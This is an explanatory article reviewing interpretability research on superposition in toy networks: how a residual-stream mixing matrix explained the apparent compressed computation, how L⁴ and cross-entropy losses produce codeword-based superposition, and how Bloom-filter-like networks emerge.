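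x + ReLU(x) − W_U W_E x = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_U W_E

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, and M is the mixing matrix. Each entry off the diagonal of M is minus the dot product of two directions, and the diagonal entries are zero because every direction has length 1. M is symmetric because a dot product doesn't depend on the order of the directions. In 1,000 dimensions, the entries off the diagonal have a standard deviation of 1/√1000, or about 0.032.

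For example, suppose the directions of features 1 and 2 have a dot product of 0.03, and only feature 2 is active, with a value of 0.5. The residual connection then adds 0.015 to output 1, which should be 0, so the neurons should supply −0.015 to cancel this. If feature 2 is −0.5, they should supply 0.015.

*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* shows that the original network is equivalent to a simpler one with no residual connection, in which 50 neurons connect 100 inputs directly to 100 outputs and the target is ReLU(x) + Mx. The simpler network reproduced the original results. Bhagat and colleagues could also replace M with any matrix in the simpler network, whereas in the original the random directions determine M.

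The entries of M are small, but each output has 99 of them. If the neurons ignored M, the unwanted readings would add about 0.033 to the per-feature loss (this calculation is in neither paper). A network that computed 50 ReLUs exactly and did nothing about M would therefore score 0.116 on the actual task, not 0.083. Bhagat and colleagues note that 0.083 holds only when M is zero. They kept it as a reference line and did not work out how the naive solution should adapt.

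Braun and colleagues had kept the random directions fixed partly to make it easier to calculate the best solution with one feature per neuron, but the calculation left out the mixing that those directions caused.

### Noise that stays the same

Bhagat and colleagues describe the targets as noisy. In machine learning, label noise usually means errors unrelated to the input, such as a photograph of a cat mislabeled "dog". A network can memorize such errors if it sees the same examples repeatedly, but it can't predict them on new examples, where they only add to its loss.

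The mixing term is different because the directions in M never change. A computer drew them at random once, before training. The same input therefore always has the same target, and Mx is a linear function that a network can learn.

If the computer drew a new M for every input, the mixing would average out to zero and a network could do no better than ignore it. The extra 0.033 would then be unavoidable, and computing 50 ReLUs exactly would again give 0.116. With a fixed M, neurons can supply part of Mx, and the features they combine can depend on M.

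A reader of the original post was surprised that compensating for the mess in the residual stream made the problem easier. The reply was that this happens only if the mess includes x itself. Random numbers unrelated to the features would not have helped.

### How an extra demand can lower the loss

The neuron described earlier computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and adds half of the result to each of two outputs. On clean targets, with one feature active at a time, it performs only as well as a neuron that computes one feature exactly and ignores the other.

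Now suppose M has an entry of 0.2 in both directions, so that each output should also contain 0.2 times the other input. The best weight from the shared neuron to each output rises from 0.5 to 0.6:

| Only active input | Clean target | Neuron supplies | Squared error | Mixed target | Neuron supplies | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 1, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.32 |
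| x₁ = −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, −0.2 | 0, 0 | 0.04 |

The average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.18. Averaging over values between −1 and 1 divides both figures by 3, so the per-feature loss falls from 0.083 to 0.060. The network still has one neuron and computes a single function of x₁ + x₂. Its loss is lower because the target now includes part of the signal that the network sends to the wrong output.

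If a neuron reads only the first feature, the loss rises to 0.093 even if the neuron also supplies the 0.2 to the second output, because the ignored feature now causes errors in two outputs. Sharing the neuron between the features, which tied with this option without the mixing, therefore gives a lower loss with it.

If the entry were −0.2, this kind of sharing would instead raise the loss, because the neuron's equal positive weights can't push one output up and the other down. But with 100 features, each feature has a positive entry in M with about 50 others, so the network can use many combinations that lower the loss.

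Such ties are common under squared error. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Linda and a co-author calculated that, when exactly one feature is active, storing three features as a triangle in two dimensions gives the same loss as storing two and dropping the third. When arrangements have the same loss, even a small term in the target can determine which one a network learns.

### Training with other mixing matrices

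Bhagat and colleagues first set M to zero and trained on clean targets. On sparse inputs, the network no longer beat the naive baseline. This rules out the idea that the 50 neurons had learned to compute 100 ReLUs despite the mixing, because in that case removing the mixing should have lowered the loss further.

The result concerns the solution that training produces, not what 50 neurons can do. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* reports that a network trained on clean targets with a different loss does share its neurons among all the features.

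They next tried three kinds of nonzero M. One came from random directions, as in the original. Another had entries drawn independently from a normal distribution. The last was a random matrix made symmetric by copying the entries on one side of the diagonal to the other. All three gave networks that beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs and did worse on dense ones. So any random mixing gives the advantage, even without a residual stream or directions of length 1.

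The fully random matrix gave a somewhat higher loss than the original, while the symmetric one matched the original's loss almost exactly. Setting the random matrix's diagonal to zero, as in the original, brought the losses on sparse inputs even closer.

The two-feature example suggests why symmetry matters. A neuron that reads features 1 and 2 and writes to both outputs helps most when the label for each output includes some of the other feature. If one of the two matrix entries linking the features is positive, symmetry makes the other positive too. Without symmetry, in a fully random matrix, the other entry is negative half the time, and sharing the neuron then helps one output but hurts the other.

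### Changing the amount of mixing

In a more informative experiment, Bhagat and colleagues varied the size of M gradually. They drew its entries from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and trained a separate network for each of many values of σ from 0 to 0.08. As σ increased from zero, the loss fell almost in a straight line, stopped falling when σ was about 0.03, and then rose.

If the advantage came from computing the ReLUs in superposition, the loss should have been lowest at σ = 0, where the neurons only have to compute the ReLUs, and should have risen with more mixing. Instead, it fell steadily as mixing increased. That is also hard to explain if training only needs some mixing to work, because a small amount might then give the full benefit.

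The best amount of mixing was close to the amount in the original model. Bhagat and colleagues call this a coincidence, because Braun and colleagues had chosen a width of 1,000 for unrelated reasons. But the width sets the size of M, so when Braun and colleagues chose a width at which the network won, they also selected an amount of mixing that let it win.

This also explains why narrow streams did worse. In 100 dimensions, the entries of M are typically 0.1, which is beyond the range of the sweep and far past its lowest point. That much interference hurt the network, but a moderate amount had produced the good results in 1,000 dimensions.

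### Moving a trained network to clean targets

Braun and colleagues had suspected that the network needed the residual stream to train successfully, but that the residual stream was not what lowered the loss. A network may need a particular starting point or an easier version of a task to find a good solution, and the solution may keep working without that help.

To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on clean targets. Its loss immediately jumped to or above the naive baseline. If the mixing had only helped training find a way to compute 100 ReLUs, the network would already have had that solution and could have kept it.

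The jump in loss alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that has learned to supply part of Mx will make errors once Mx is removed from the target, even if it also computes the ReLUs well. Supplying all of Mx would add 0.033 to the loss, enough to lift a loss of 0.06 above the baseline. The stronger evidence is that further training did not bring the loss back below the baseline. The network could have unlearned the mixing and kept the rest, but apparently no better solution was nearby.

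### Which directions the neurons use

The trained weights also depend on M. In the simplified network, W_in connects the inputs directly to the neurons, and W_out connects the neurons directly to the outputs. Without their ReLUs, the neurons would multiply the input by a single matrix, W_out W_in, which can preserve at most 50 directions of the 100-dimensional input because there are only 50 neurons.

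An eigenvector of M is a direction that M only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For the two-feature M with off-diagonal entries of 0.2, the eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 0.2, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue −0.2. The neuron in the example received x₁ + x₂, which corresponds to (1, 1), the direction with the positive eigenvalue.

The trained network did the same on a larger scale. Its neurons read from and wrote to directions mostly in the space spanned by the roughly 50 eigenvectors of M with positive eigenvalues. The fit was slightly better for the 50 directions that I + M stretches most. When Bhagat and colleagues passed each direction through W_out W_in, about 50 came out pointing almost the same way as before, and the match dropped sharply for the rest.

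Fifty neurons can't preserve more than 50 directions, so the number is no surprise. Which 50 they preserved is informative, because the 100 ReLUs treat all features alike and don't favor the top directions of M over any others. M's values also fell off smoothly, as they do for most random matrices, with no gap at 50.

The entries of W_out W_in were also strongly correlated with those of M, apart from the diagonal entries, which were larger by a roughly constant amount. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that the off-diagonal entries reproduce the mixing and that the offset on the diagonal accounts for the ReLUs. Most of the input weights were zero or positive, and both weight matrices had few large entries.

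These correlations alone would not prove that M caused the low loss, but together with the experiments that changed M, they indicate how the network used M.

### An estimate of the loss

The following estimate of how much a network could gain in this way is not from any of the papers. It assumes that one feature is active at a time, no input weight is negative, and M is a random symmetric matrix.

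Under these assumptions, the neurons have only two modes. If the active feature is positive, every ReLU passes its input on unchanged, so the neurons multiply x by A = W_out W_in. The target is then (I + M)x. If the active feature is negative, all the neurons output zero and the network misses the whole target, which is Mx. Half the inputs are of each kind and the squares of their values average 1/3, so for 100 features

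loss = (‖I + M − A‖² + ‖M‖²)/600

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. With M = 0, the best A reproduces 50 of the 100 directions and misses 50, so the loss is 50/600, the naive baseline.

With mixing, some directions matter more than others. I + M scales each eigenvector of M by 1 + λ, where λ is its eigenvalue. The best A keeps the 50 directions with positive λ, because their values of 1 + λ are largest, and omits those with negative λ. Each omitted direction adds (1 + λ)², which is less than 1, to the error.

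For a large random symmetric matrix, the eigenvalues follow a known distribution shaped like a semicircle. If s = 10σ, where 10 is the square root of the number of features, they run from −2s to 2s. In the omitted half, λ averages −0.849s and λ² averages s². The first term in the formula is therefore 50(1 − 1.698s + s²) and the second is 100s², so

loss ≈ 0.0833 − 0.1415s + 0.25s²

| σ | Estimated per-feature loss |
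|---|---|
| 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.01 | 0.072 |
| 0.02 | 0.065 |
| 0.03 | 0.063 |
| 0.04 | 0.067 |
| 0.06 | 0.088 |
| 0.08 | 0.130 |

At σ = 0.032, the estimated loss is 0.064, compared with about 0.06 for the trained network. The linear term is the reduction in loss from selecting which directions to keep. The squared term is the loss added by the additional errors, and it outweighs the reduction as the mixing grows. When each neuron reads only one feature, this selection isn't possible, so the errors add the same loss without the reduction, and the loss is about 0.108 at this σ.

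The estimate has the same shape as the measured curve. It falls almost linearly at first, reaches its lowest point at about σ = 0.028 and then rises. But the position of that lowest point may match the measured one partly by luck, because the networks in the sweep seem to have had matrices without symmetry. For such matrices, the same reasoning gives a loss of about 0.0833 − 0.1s + 0.25s², which reaches its minimum of 0.073 at σ = 0.02.

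Two of the simplifications also affect the estimate in opposite directions. The best A may be impossible to build from 50 neurons without negative input weights, so the true loss under these assumptions could be higher than estimated. But the trained network had some negative input weights, which let neurons respond to negative inputs and can lower the loss. The trained network scored slightly better than the estimate, which suggests that these weights helped.

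The estimate also accounts for the network's responses to single inputs. The diagonal entries of A, which give the height of each feature's response, average 0.5 + 0.424s, or 0.63 at σ = 0.032. Braun and colleagues measured about 0.6, and Bhagat and colleagues about 70 percent.

It also explains why each response looked like a ReLU. When only one input is nonzero and no input weight is negative, every neuron outputs a multiple of that input if the input is positive, and zero if it is negative. Every output is then a multiple of the same ReLU, no matter how many features share the neurons. Fifty neurons that each responded to a weighted sum would therefore produce 100 similar curves, so the curves were not evidence that the network computed 100 separate functions.

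### A network built from the mixing matrix

If the mixing explains the low loss, a network built from M alone should also beat the naive baseline. Bhagat and colleagues tested this by building a network from M without any training on the ReLU task. They used semi-non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a matrix as the product of two smaller ones, one of which has no negative entries. They used the non-negative matrix for the input weights, since the trained input weights were mostly non-negative, and the other for the output weights.

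The factorization of M gave a loss below the 0.0833 baseline over a range of values of σ. As with the trained networks, the loss first fell and then rose as σ increased. The original claim relied on a loss below this baseline, but factorizing M produces one without any search for a way to compute 100 ReLUs.

The reconstruction was only partly successful. Its loss was higher than the trained network's, and it beat the baseline over a narrower range of σ. Its weights had fewer near-zero entries than the trained network's, and their relation to M looked quite different. The trained network therefore does something that the factorization doesn't capture.

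This unexplained part might come from training making better use of M. The factorization minimizes the error in approximating a matrix, which is not quite the loss of a network with ReLUs, while training can adjust both sets of weights to the actual loss. The unexplained part could also include a small amount of computation in superposition that occurs only when the targets are mixed, since the experiment with clean targets rules out only an advantage that exists without mixing.

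### Why only "probably"?

Bhagat and colleagues put "probably" in their title and acknowledge that they did not fully reverse-engineer the network. They don't know exactly how the numbers in W_out W_in follow from those in M. Lowering the rank of M (the number of independent directions it acts on) sometimes raised the loss and sometimes lowered it, and they did not explain why.

Their tests concern the network with a single layer of 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues also trained a version with two layers of 25 neurons that used the same fixed directions and kind of residual connection. The same subtraction shows that its neurons together also had to supply ReLU(x) + Mx, so its performance needs the same scrutiny.

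The evidence against the original interpretation is nevertheless strong, because it comes from several kinds of test that could have failed independently. The advantage disappeared without M, changed smoothly with M's size, and also disappeared with clean targets. The weights also followed M's directions. Any explanation that leaves M out would have to account for all of these results.

### Is the mixing itself unrealistic?

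Real networks also have something like this mixing, so calling it an artifact of the setup can be misleading. A transformer's residual stream carries many features along overlapping directions, so later layers receive each feature with some interference. Their neurons may have to correct this interference or may come to use it.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, measured how much interference such directions cause. For 40 published matrices of directions, most of them from sparse autoencoders, they calculated how much the features would leak into one another's readings under the best possible linear readout. A formula gives the smallest possible average leakage for any number of features and dimensions. Random directions exceeded this minimum by at most 0.05 percent, and the published directions by 0.6 to 20 percent.

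Sparse autoencoders trained on a randomly initialized copy of a model came within about 0.7 percent of the minimum. Borobia and colleagues therefore attribute the trained model's excess to what it had learned, not to the method of finding directions. Their figures depend on the autoencoders' directions being a reasonable stand-in for the model's features, which nobody can check directly. Still, the figures give no reason to think that real models are free of the interference in the toy network.

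The interference in the toy network was avoidable, however. The network had 100 features in 1,000 dimensions, so a different linear readout could have recovered every feature exactly. The features interfered because the network read each one along its own direction instead of a direction adjusted for the overlaps. In a real layer with more features than dimensions, no linear readout can recover every feature exactly.

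The random directions were also fixed, whereas a language model learns its own. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on Wikipedia and found that words that appear together had overlapping directions, which made some of the interference useful. A mixing matrix taken from a real model would probably have similar structure, and we can infer little from the toy network about how neurons would respond to it.

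The compressed computation model might still be useful for studying how neurons deal with a mixed residual stream. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard weights caused by interference as a central obstacle to understanding a model's circuits as a whole. A toy model of that problem would study the mixing itself. It would compare the trained network with the best network that handles the mixing in a known way, whereas Braun and colleagues compared theirs with one that had no mixing to handle.

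## Does the choice of loss decide whether superposition appears?

When Bhagat and colleagues trained on clean targets, the networks no longer beat the naive baseline. But their experiment, like that of Braun and colleagues, used mean squared error as the loss. In a July 2026 LessWrong post, Linda and Phil argue that squared error does not favor superposition in a network with a linear readout.

Linda ran into this while training a network to hold many small circuits. With noise added to the input, the network used almost as few neurons per circuit as it could. The noise was supposed to make it compromise between using few neurons per circuit, which lets less noise through, and using many, which makes the circuits easier to tell apart.

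### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two dimensions for three features, and exactly one feature is active at a time, with the value 1. The network should output 1 for the active feature and 0 for the other two. There are three possible inputs with three outputs each, so the loss is an average over nine errors.

The network can give two features a dimension each and drop the third. Eight of the nine outputs are then correct. The other is 0 when it should be 1, so the mean squared error is 1/9.

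It can also point the three directions at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The dot product of any two directions of length 1 is then −½, so the active feature reads 1 and the others read −½. If the readout multiplies every reading by a constant c, the squared errors for one input add up to

(1 − c)² + 2(c/2)²

This is smallest at c = 2/3. The output for the active feature is then 2/3 instead of 1, and the outputs for the other two are −1/3 instead of 0. All nine errors have size 1/3, so the mean squared error is again 1/9.

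A third option is to give one feature its own dimension and merge the other two, so that both read ½ whenever either is active. This also costs 1/9. The three options differ if the loss is the mean fourth power of the error, called the L⁴ loss (the last column below is not from the post):

| Arrangement | The nine errors | Mean squared error | L⁴ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | One of 1, eight of 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
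| Merge two features | Four of ½, five of 0 | 1/9 | 1/36 |
| Triangle | Nine of 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/81 |

One error of 1 adds as much to squared error as nine errors of 1/3 combined, but nine times as much to L⁴ loss.

### How general is the tie?

Linda and Phil found the same tie for four features arranged as a tetrahedron in three dimensions. They suspect that with one active feature, every arrangement that uses all the dimensions has the same squared error once the readout is tuned for each feature. The AI model Opus gave them a proof of this, but they had not checked it closely enough to trust it.

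Their suspicion is correct, by a standard fact of linear algebra. With the best linear readout, the network projects each input onto a subspace with as many dimensions as the layer. For n features and m dimensions, the squared errors over all n inputs add up to exactly n − m for any such subspace. With 100 features and 50 dimensions, the total is always 50. The arrangement of the features only affects how this total is divided among them. For example, 50 features can have a squared error of 1 each, or all 100 can have a squared error of 0.5 each.

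The post's general calculation used random directions and a single constant c for every feature. For 100 features in 50 dimensions, this gives a squared error of about 0.66 per input, compared with 0.5 for dropping half the features. Random directions do worse here because some features have closer neighbors than others and need a different constant.

The authors admit several gaps in their argument. When more than one feature is active, they only approximate the losses of the arrangements without superposition, although the true losses are lower, which helps their case. They assumed that random directions were a good form of superposition, even though the triangle and the tetrahedron do better. They also did not consider inputs in which the number of active features varies.

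The projection argument can fill part of the last gap for the compressed computation model. (This calculation is in none of the papers.) Whatever its 50 neurons compute, a linear readout of 50 numbers can only reach a 50-dimensional part of the 100-dimensional output space. The clean targets, ReLU(x), have the same average squared size in every direction except the one in which all the outputs rise together, where it is larger. It follows that no network of this kind can have a per-feature loss below

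1/12 − p/32

This equals the loss of the naive baseline with the best constant added. At p = 0.01 it is 0.083, so no amount of training could have got a 50-neuron network to 0.06 on clean targets. Under squared error, computing 100 functions in superposition could at best match the loss from computing 50 and guessing the rest.

Linda and Phil don't claim that squared error always prevents superposition. A network may end up with something like superposition just because of its random starting weights.

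### Experiments with four losses

To check their conclusion, Linda and Phil trained linear networks to reproduce three, four or five features through two dimensions, with one feature active. They also tried five features with two active. They trained each kind of network five times with each of four losses.

The four losses were squared error, L⁴, cross-entropy and binary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, converts the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the right answer. Binary cross-entropy treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question.

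With one active feature, squared error was the only loss that gave no clear pattern. The directions differed from run to run, and some nearly coincided, as the tie predicts. Under L⁴ loss, the networks avoided negative overlap as much as positive overlap, since both cause errors of the same size. Cross-entropy arguably produced the best superposition, but the version tested only works when there is a single right answer. With binary cross-entropy and more than three features, the networks represented two almost at right angles and dropped the rest. The proposed explanation is that this loss penalizes positive interference especially heavily.

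With two active features, the results were messy for all four losses, so the experiments support the claim mainly where the algebra is already exact.

### Why the 2022 model worked anyway

Elhage and colleagues found superposition even with squared error, because their network applied a ReLU to each output. With c = 1, the triangle's readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. All nine errors become zero, while dropping a feature still gives a loss of 1/9.

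The compressed computation model has ReLUs too, but they come before the readout, so they cannot remove interference that the readout creates. Adding ReLUs at the output would remove the need for compression, since those 100 units could compute the 100 functions by themselves. To favor superposition without adding nonlinear units, a researcher has to change the loss.

### Training on the fourth power of the error

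*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, by Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim, does this with 100 features and 50 ReLU neurons without biases. Each feature is active with probability 0.02, so two are active on average, with values between −1 and 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection, so the target is exactly ReLU(x) and M is zero.

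Under squared error, the network learned half the features almost perfectly and ignored the rest. Under L⁴ loss, it learned all 100 about equally well. To compare how evenly the networks learned the features, each feature's squared error was measured on inputs where the feature was positive. The standard deviation of these errors divided by their mean was 0.999 for the network trained on squared error and 0.031 for the one trained on L⁴ loss. The ratio would be 1 for the naive solution, in which half the features have no error and the other half all have the same error, so the network trained on squared error almost exactly matched that solution.

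In these experiments, the fourth power gave results similar to those of every other exponent tested except the usual 2. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 all gave values between 0.028 and 0.046, and repeated runs changed them by at most 0.003.

The naive baseline's L⁴ loss was about 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant to the ignored outputs reduced the ratio to about 26.

### How the network shares its neurons

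Each feature has large positive input weights, averaging 0.34, to between five and seven neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this set of neurons the feature's codeword. The feature's weights to all the other neurons are slightly negative, averaging −0.02. Each neuron belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features.

When a single feature has the value 1, its codeword neurons output about 0.34 each, and the ReLU sets all the other neurons to zero. When the feature is −1, its codeword neurons output zero and the others output only about 0.02. Each feature has a unique codeword, so the readout identifies the feature by which neurons are active.

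This was tested by taking the activations that one feature produced in its codeword neurons and placing them on the codeword neurons of another feature with a codeword of the same length. For every such pair, the strongest output was that of the second feature. Which feature has the strongest output therefore depends on which neurons are active, not on the exact sizes of their activations.

The readout is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights. The input weights have no inverse because they map 100 features to 50 neurons, and a pseudoinverse is the nearest thing to one. The two matrices had a similarity of 0.996, where 1 means identical up to scaling. Replacing the trained readout with the pseudoinverse raised the loss by 15 percent.

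Because codewords overlap, an active feature also affects the outputs of features that share its neurons. The network limits this effect by making all its responses too small. When a single input was positive, its output averaged 0.81 of the correct value, and the response was nearly identical for all 100 features.

### Rebuilding it from three numbers

If this account is right, most individual weights should be unimportant. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept the trained network's codewords but replaced its weights with three numbers: the weight to every neuron in a feature's codeword, the weight to every neuron outside it, and the scale of a pseudoinverse readout. After they tuned these numbers, the loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network.

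They then replaced the codewords with ones they had designed. In the best design, every codeword had five neurons and every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords. They also swapped neurons between codewords at random, keeping a swap only if it didn't increase the overlaps. This design gave a loss 1.12 times that of the trained network. The loss was 1.67 times as high without the swaps, and 1.90 times as high with random codewords and no swaps.

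Reducing overlap matters so much because L⁴ loss raises each error to the fourth power. Suppose the readout averages a feature's five codeword neurons. If another feature with the value 1 shares one of them, it causes an error of 0.2, and if it shares two, 0.4. The second error adds 16 times as much as the first to the L⁴ loss, but only 4 times as much to the squared error.

Counting pairs of neurons may explain why five was the best codeword length, though this argument is not in the paper. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs. If no two codewords share more than one neuron, each pair can appear in only one codeword. A hundred codewords of five neurons use 1,000 pairs, fewer than the 1,225 available. With six neurons each, they would need 1,500, so some codewords would have to share at least two neurons.

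Hänni and colleagues had proposed random sparse codes of this kind in theoretical work, though for logical ANDs. The resemblance is informative because nobody specified the codewords in training.

### What is still unexplained

The designed networks come close to the trained network's loss, but none has a lower loss. The gap comes from the individual input weights and the readout. Giving each input weight its own value, while keeping the codewords and a pseudoinverse readout, lowered the loss from 1.13 to 1.05 times the trained network's. Training the readout instead lowered it to 1.06 times.

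Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller input weights, which accounts for about 67 percent of the variance in those weights. But the best weights varied almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, so differences in that number can't be the only reason the weights vary.

Restoring the random 1,000-dimensional directions of the original model, but not the residual connection, barely changed the results, and the swap test still succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. A network ten times as large, with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, also spread its error evenly, with a figure of 0.06. The authors did not look for codewords in this larger network, and they describe the result as an indication of superposition, not a confirmation.

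### Why even error is not enough

The original compressed computation model also treated its features alike, and its advantage came from M. Equal performance across features doesn't require superposition. If each of the 50 neurons merges two features, as in the earlier example, all 100 features have the same error, but the network can't distinguish the two features in a pair.

Borobia and colleagues similarly show that a set of directions can have the smallest possible average interference even if it consists of exact duplicates, in which case no readout could distinguish a feature from its copy.

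The merged pairs are also a better baseline than the ones in the L⁴ study. With one feature active, the naive baseline makes a full-size error if that feature is in the half it ignores, whereas merging makes two half-size errors whichever feature is active. Merging therefore cuts the naive baseline's L⁴ loss to a quarter, from about 28 times the trained network's loss to about 7 times. The trained network's loss is still clearly lower, and the network passes the swap test, which merged pairs would fail whenever the two features tested shared a neuron.

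This result is informative because the target contains only the 100 ReLUs, whereas in the original model a network could lower its loss by supplying part of Mx. A network that computes all 100 with small errors has to distinguish more features than it has neurons, and the codewords explain how it does so.

The L⁴ network would nevertheless have done worse than the naive baseline in the original comparison, which used squared error. Its responses to single positive inputs form a 100-by-100 table with about 0.81 in each diagonal entry. Since only 50 neurons produce the table, its rank is at most 50. An inequality that Borobia and colleagues use implies that the off-diagonal entries are typically at least 0.08. A feature with the value 1 therefore produces about 0.81 in its own output and an error of around 0.08 in each of the others. Adding up the squares gives a per-feature squared error of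 at least 0.115 when one feature is active, compared with 0.083 for the naive baseline.

The network thus made many small errors instead of a few large ones, and the squares of the small ones add up to more. The published comparison of features doesn't show this, because it scores each feature only when it is positive. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the outputs are for. If a later layer only has to detect which features are active, missing half of them is a bigger problem than an error of 0.08, which is easy to ignore.

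### A separate comparison of the two losses

Borobia and colleagues also trained 400 small networks to compare the two losses. In networks with twice as many features as neurons, L⁴ loss brought the average interference, under the best linear readout, to within 0.06 percent of the minimum. Squared error left it 19 to 32 times above the minimum because some features had much shorter directions than others.

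They also calculated how many features could be active before at least one became impossible to detect with a linear readout and a threshold. After training on L⁴ loss, networks with 50 neurons could handle four active features and networks with 400 neurons ten. After training on squared error, no network could handle more than one. These are worst-case limits, since a single undetectable feature counts as a failure.

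But random directions, without any training, did almost as well as L⁴ training. They could handle three active features with 50 neurons and eight with 400. Before rounding to whole numbers, the advantage of training fell from 42 percent to 18 percent as the networks grew. Borobia and colleagues trained every width for the same number of steps, so the larger networks may have needed more training. The large difference between the losses therefore comes mostly from squared error doing badly, and less from L⁴ training finding an exceptionally good arrangement.

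### A network that learns a Bloom filter

In *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, Gibson (2026) found similar codewords in a network trained on a different task with a different loss. The input is a weighted sum of a few randomly chosen tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Whatever the weights, the network has to give each of these tokens the same probability and all others none. Its vocabulary has many more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by an amount that training can't change.

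The trained network assigns a small set of neurons to each token, apparently at random. Gibson compares it to a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items are in a set by switching on several positions for each one. An item counts as present if all its positions are on. For example, suppose four tokens have these positions:

| Token | Positions |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 9 |
| B | 2, 4, 11 |
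| C | 1, 2, 11 |
| D | 1, 2, 7 |

Storing A and B switches on positions 1, 2, 4, 9 and 11. Token D correctly counts as absent because position 7 is off. But all of C's positions are on, so C counts as present although nobody stored it. A Bloom filter occasionally gives such false positives, but it never misses a stored item.

The network behaved in much the same way. Its hidden layer gave roughly equal activations to all the neurons that belonged to at least one input token, and each token's output then depended on how many of its neurons were active. On most inputs, the network divided nearly all the probability equally among the correct tokens. On a few, it included one extra token, and in the example Gibson examined, each of that token's neurons also belonged to at least one correct token. Tokens with one neuron that no correct token shared received much less probability.

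This loss penalizes rare mistakes only slightly. If there are ten correct tokens, one false positive lowers the probability of each from 1/10 to 1/11, which adds about 0.095 to the loss. Gibson's network is therefore almost exactly right on most inputs and clearly wrong on a few, whereas the L⁴ network makes small errors on almost every input.

Gibson could not explain why the probabilities were so nearly equal, since the measured weights implied larger differences. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim say their own account leaves almost the same details unexplained. They credit Gibson with the first toy model in which computation in superposition arose through training. It is debatable whether Gibson's model meets the strict definition, because converting outputs into probabilities applies a nonlinear function to each token. The L⁴ network has no such nonlinearity after its 50 neurons.

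### Can a loss manufacture superposition?

An obvious objection to the L⁴ result is that the researchers changed the loss until they got the phenomenon they wanted. Nobody trains language models on the fourth power of the error, so we might learn little about them from this result.

A loss can make superposition too easy. Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition* (2025), removed the ReLU from the 2022 model and compressed 100 features into two dimensions. Each training example had one target feature with a value between 0 and 1, and possibly others with values up to 0.1. The loss counted only the error on the target feature. When they activated one feature at a time after training, the strongest output was the correct one for 31 of the 100 features. When they trained with only the target feature active, the strongest output was correct for more than 50.

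In the comments, a researcher objected that the results did not apply to superposition, because ignoring inactive features had always made the task "unrealistically easy" in similar experiments at Apollo, an AI safety organization. In the extreme case where only one feature is ever active, a network can add all 100 features in a single dimension and copy the result to every output. The output for the active feature is always correct and the loss ignores the others, so the loss is zero even though the network does not encode which feature is active.

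Another commenter said that scoring only the target felt like cheating. According to the reply, the experiment does work only because of this choice, but real models might have an effective way of handling a lot of interference. Roe and Goldstein had been thinking partly of cross-entropy, which is also computed only from the probability of the right answer. But that probability falls when any other output rises, so cross-entropy does penalize interference. L⁴ loss counts the errors on all 100 outputs directly. The network that copies one sum to every output would score poorly under either loss.

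Cross-entropy also favors superposition in the example with three features. If the network drops one feature, then whenever that feature is active it can only guess, and the average loss is at least ln(3)/3, or about 0.37. If it arranges the features in a triangle, the correct output is always the largest, and scaling up the outputs brings the loss arbitrarily close to zero. (This calculation is not from the post.) Together with Gibson's network, this result answers much of the objection, because superposition doesn't require L⁴ loss. The tie under squared error is also a poor predictor of what happens under cross-entropy.

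The objection is stronger against the details. The codewords of five to seven neurons suit a loss that heavily penalizes large errors, and Gibson's network shows that another loss can lead to a different pattern of mistakes. Binary cross-entropy, which some classifiers use, did not reliably produce superposition.

A language model is also trained with cross-entropy only on its final predictions. Its hidden layers have no targets, so how much an error in one of them matters depends on what later layers do with it. If the later neurons have negative biases, they can filter out many small errors but not a few large ones, and the effective loss on the layer's errors would be closer to L⁴ than to squared error. If the later layers need exact values, small errors would matter more. The trained networks in these studies have only one hidden layer, so we can't use them to tell which case holds, and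 Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open whether superposition still arises when there are several.

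## Which predictions of toy models have been found in real networks?

Toy models of superposition make several predictions that researchers can check in large networks. A large network should represent more features than it has dimensions, along nearly perpendicular directions. Rare features should share directions more than common ones do. Interference should shrink as the network gets wider, and attackers should be able to use it to fool the network. If the network also computes in superposition, it should suppress interference without suppressing real features.

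A prediction can also come true for reasons unrelated to the toy model's mechanism. To show that superposition causes an effect, a researcher has to change the amount of superposition and see whether the effect changes too. This is easy in a toy model, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) report in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that they had no way to do it in a real network.

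### More features than dimensions

The last layer of a language model has more directions than dimensions by design. It scores the tokens by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix in which each row is the direction for one token. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which has more than 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. If the tokens are features, many of their directions must overlap.

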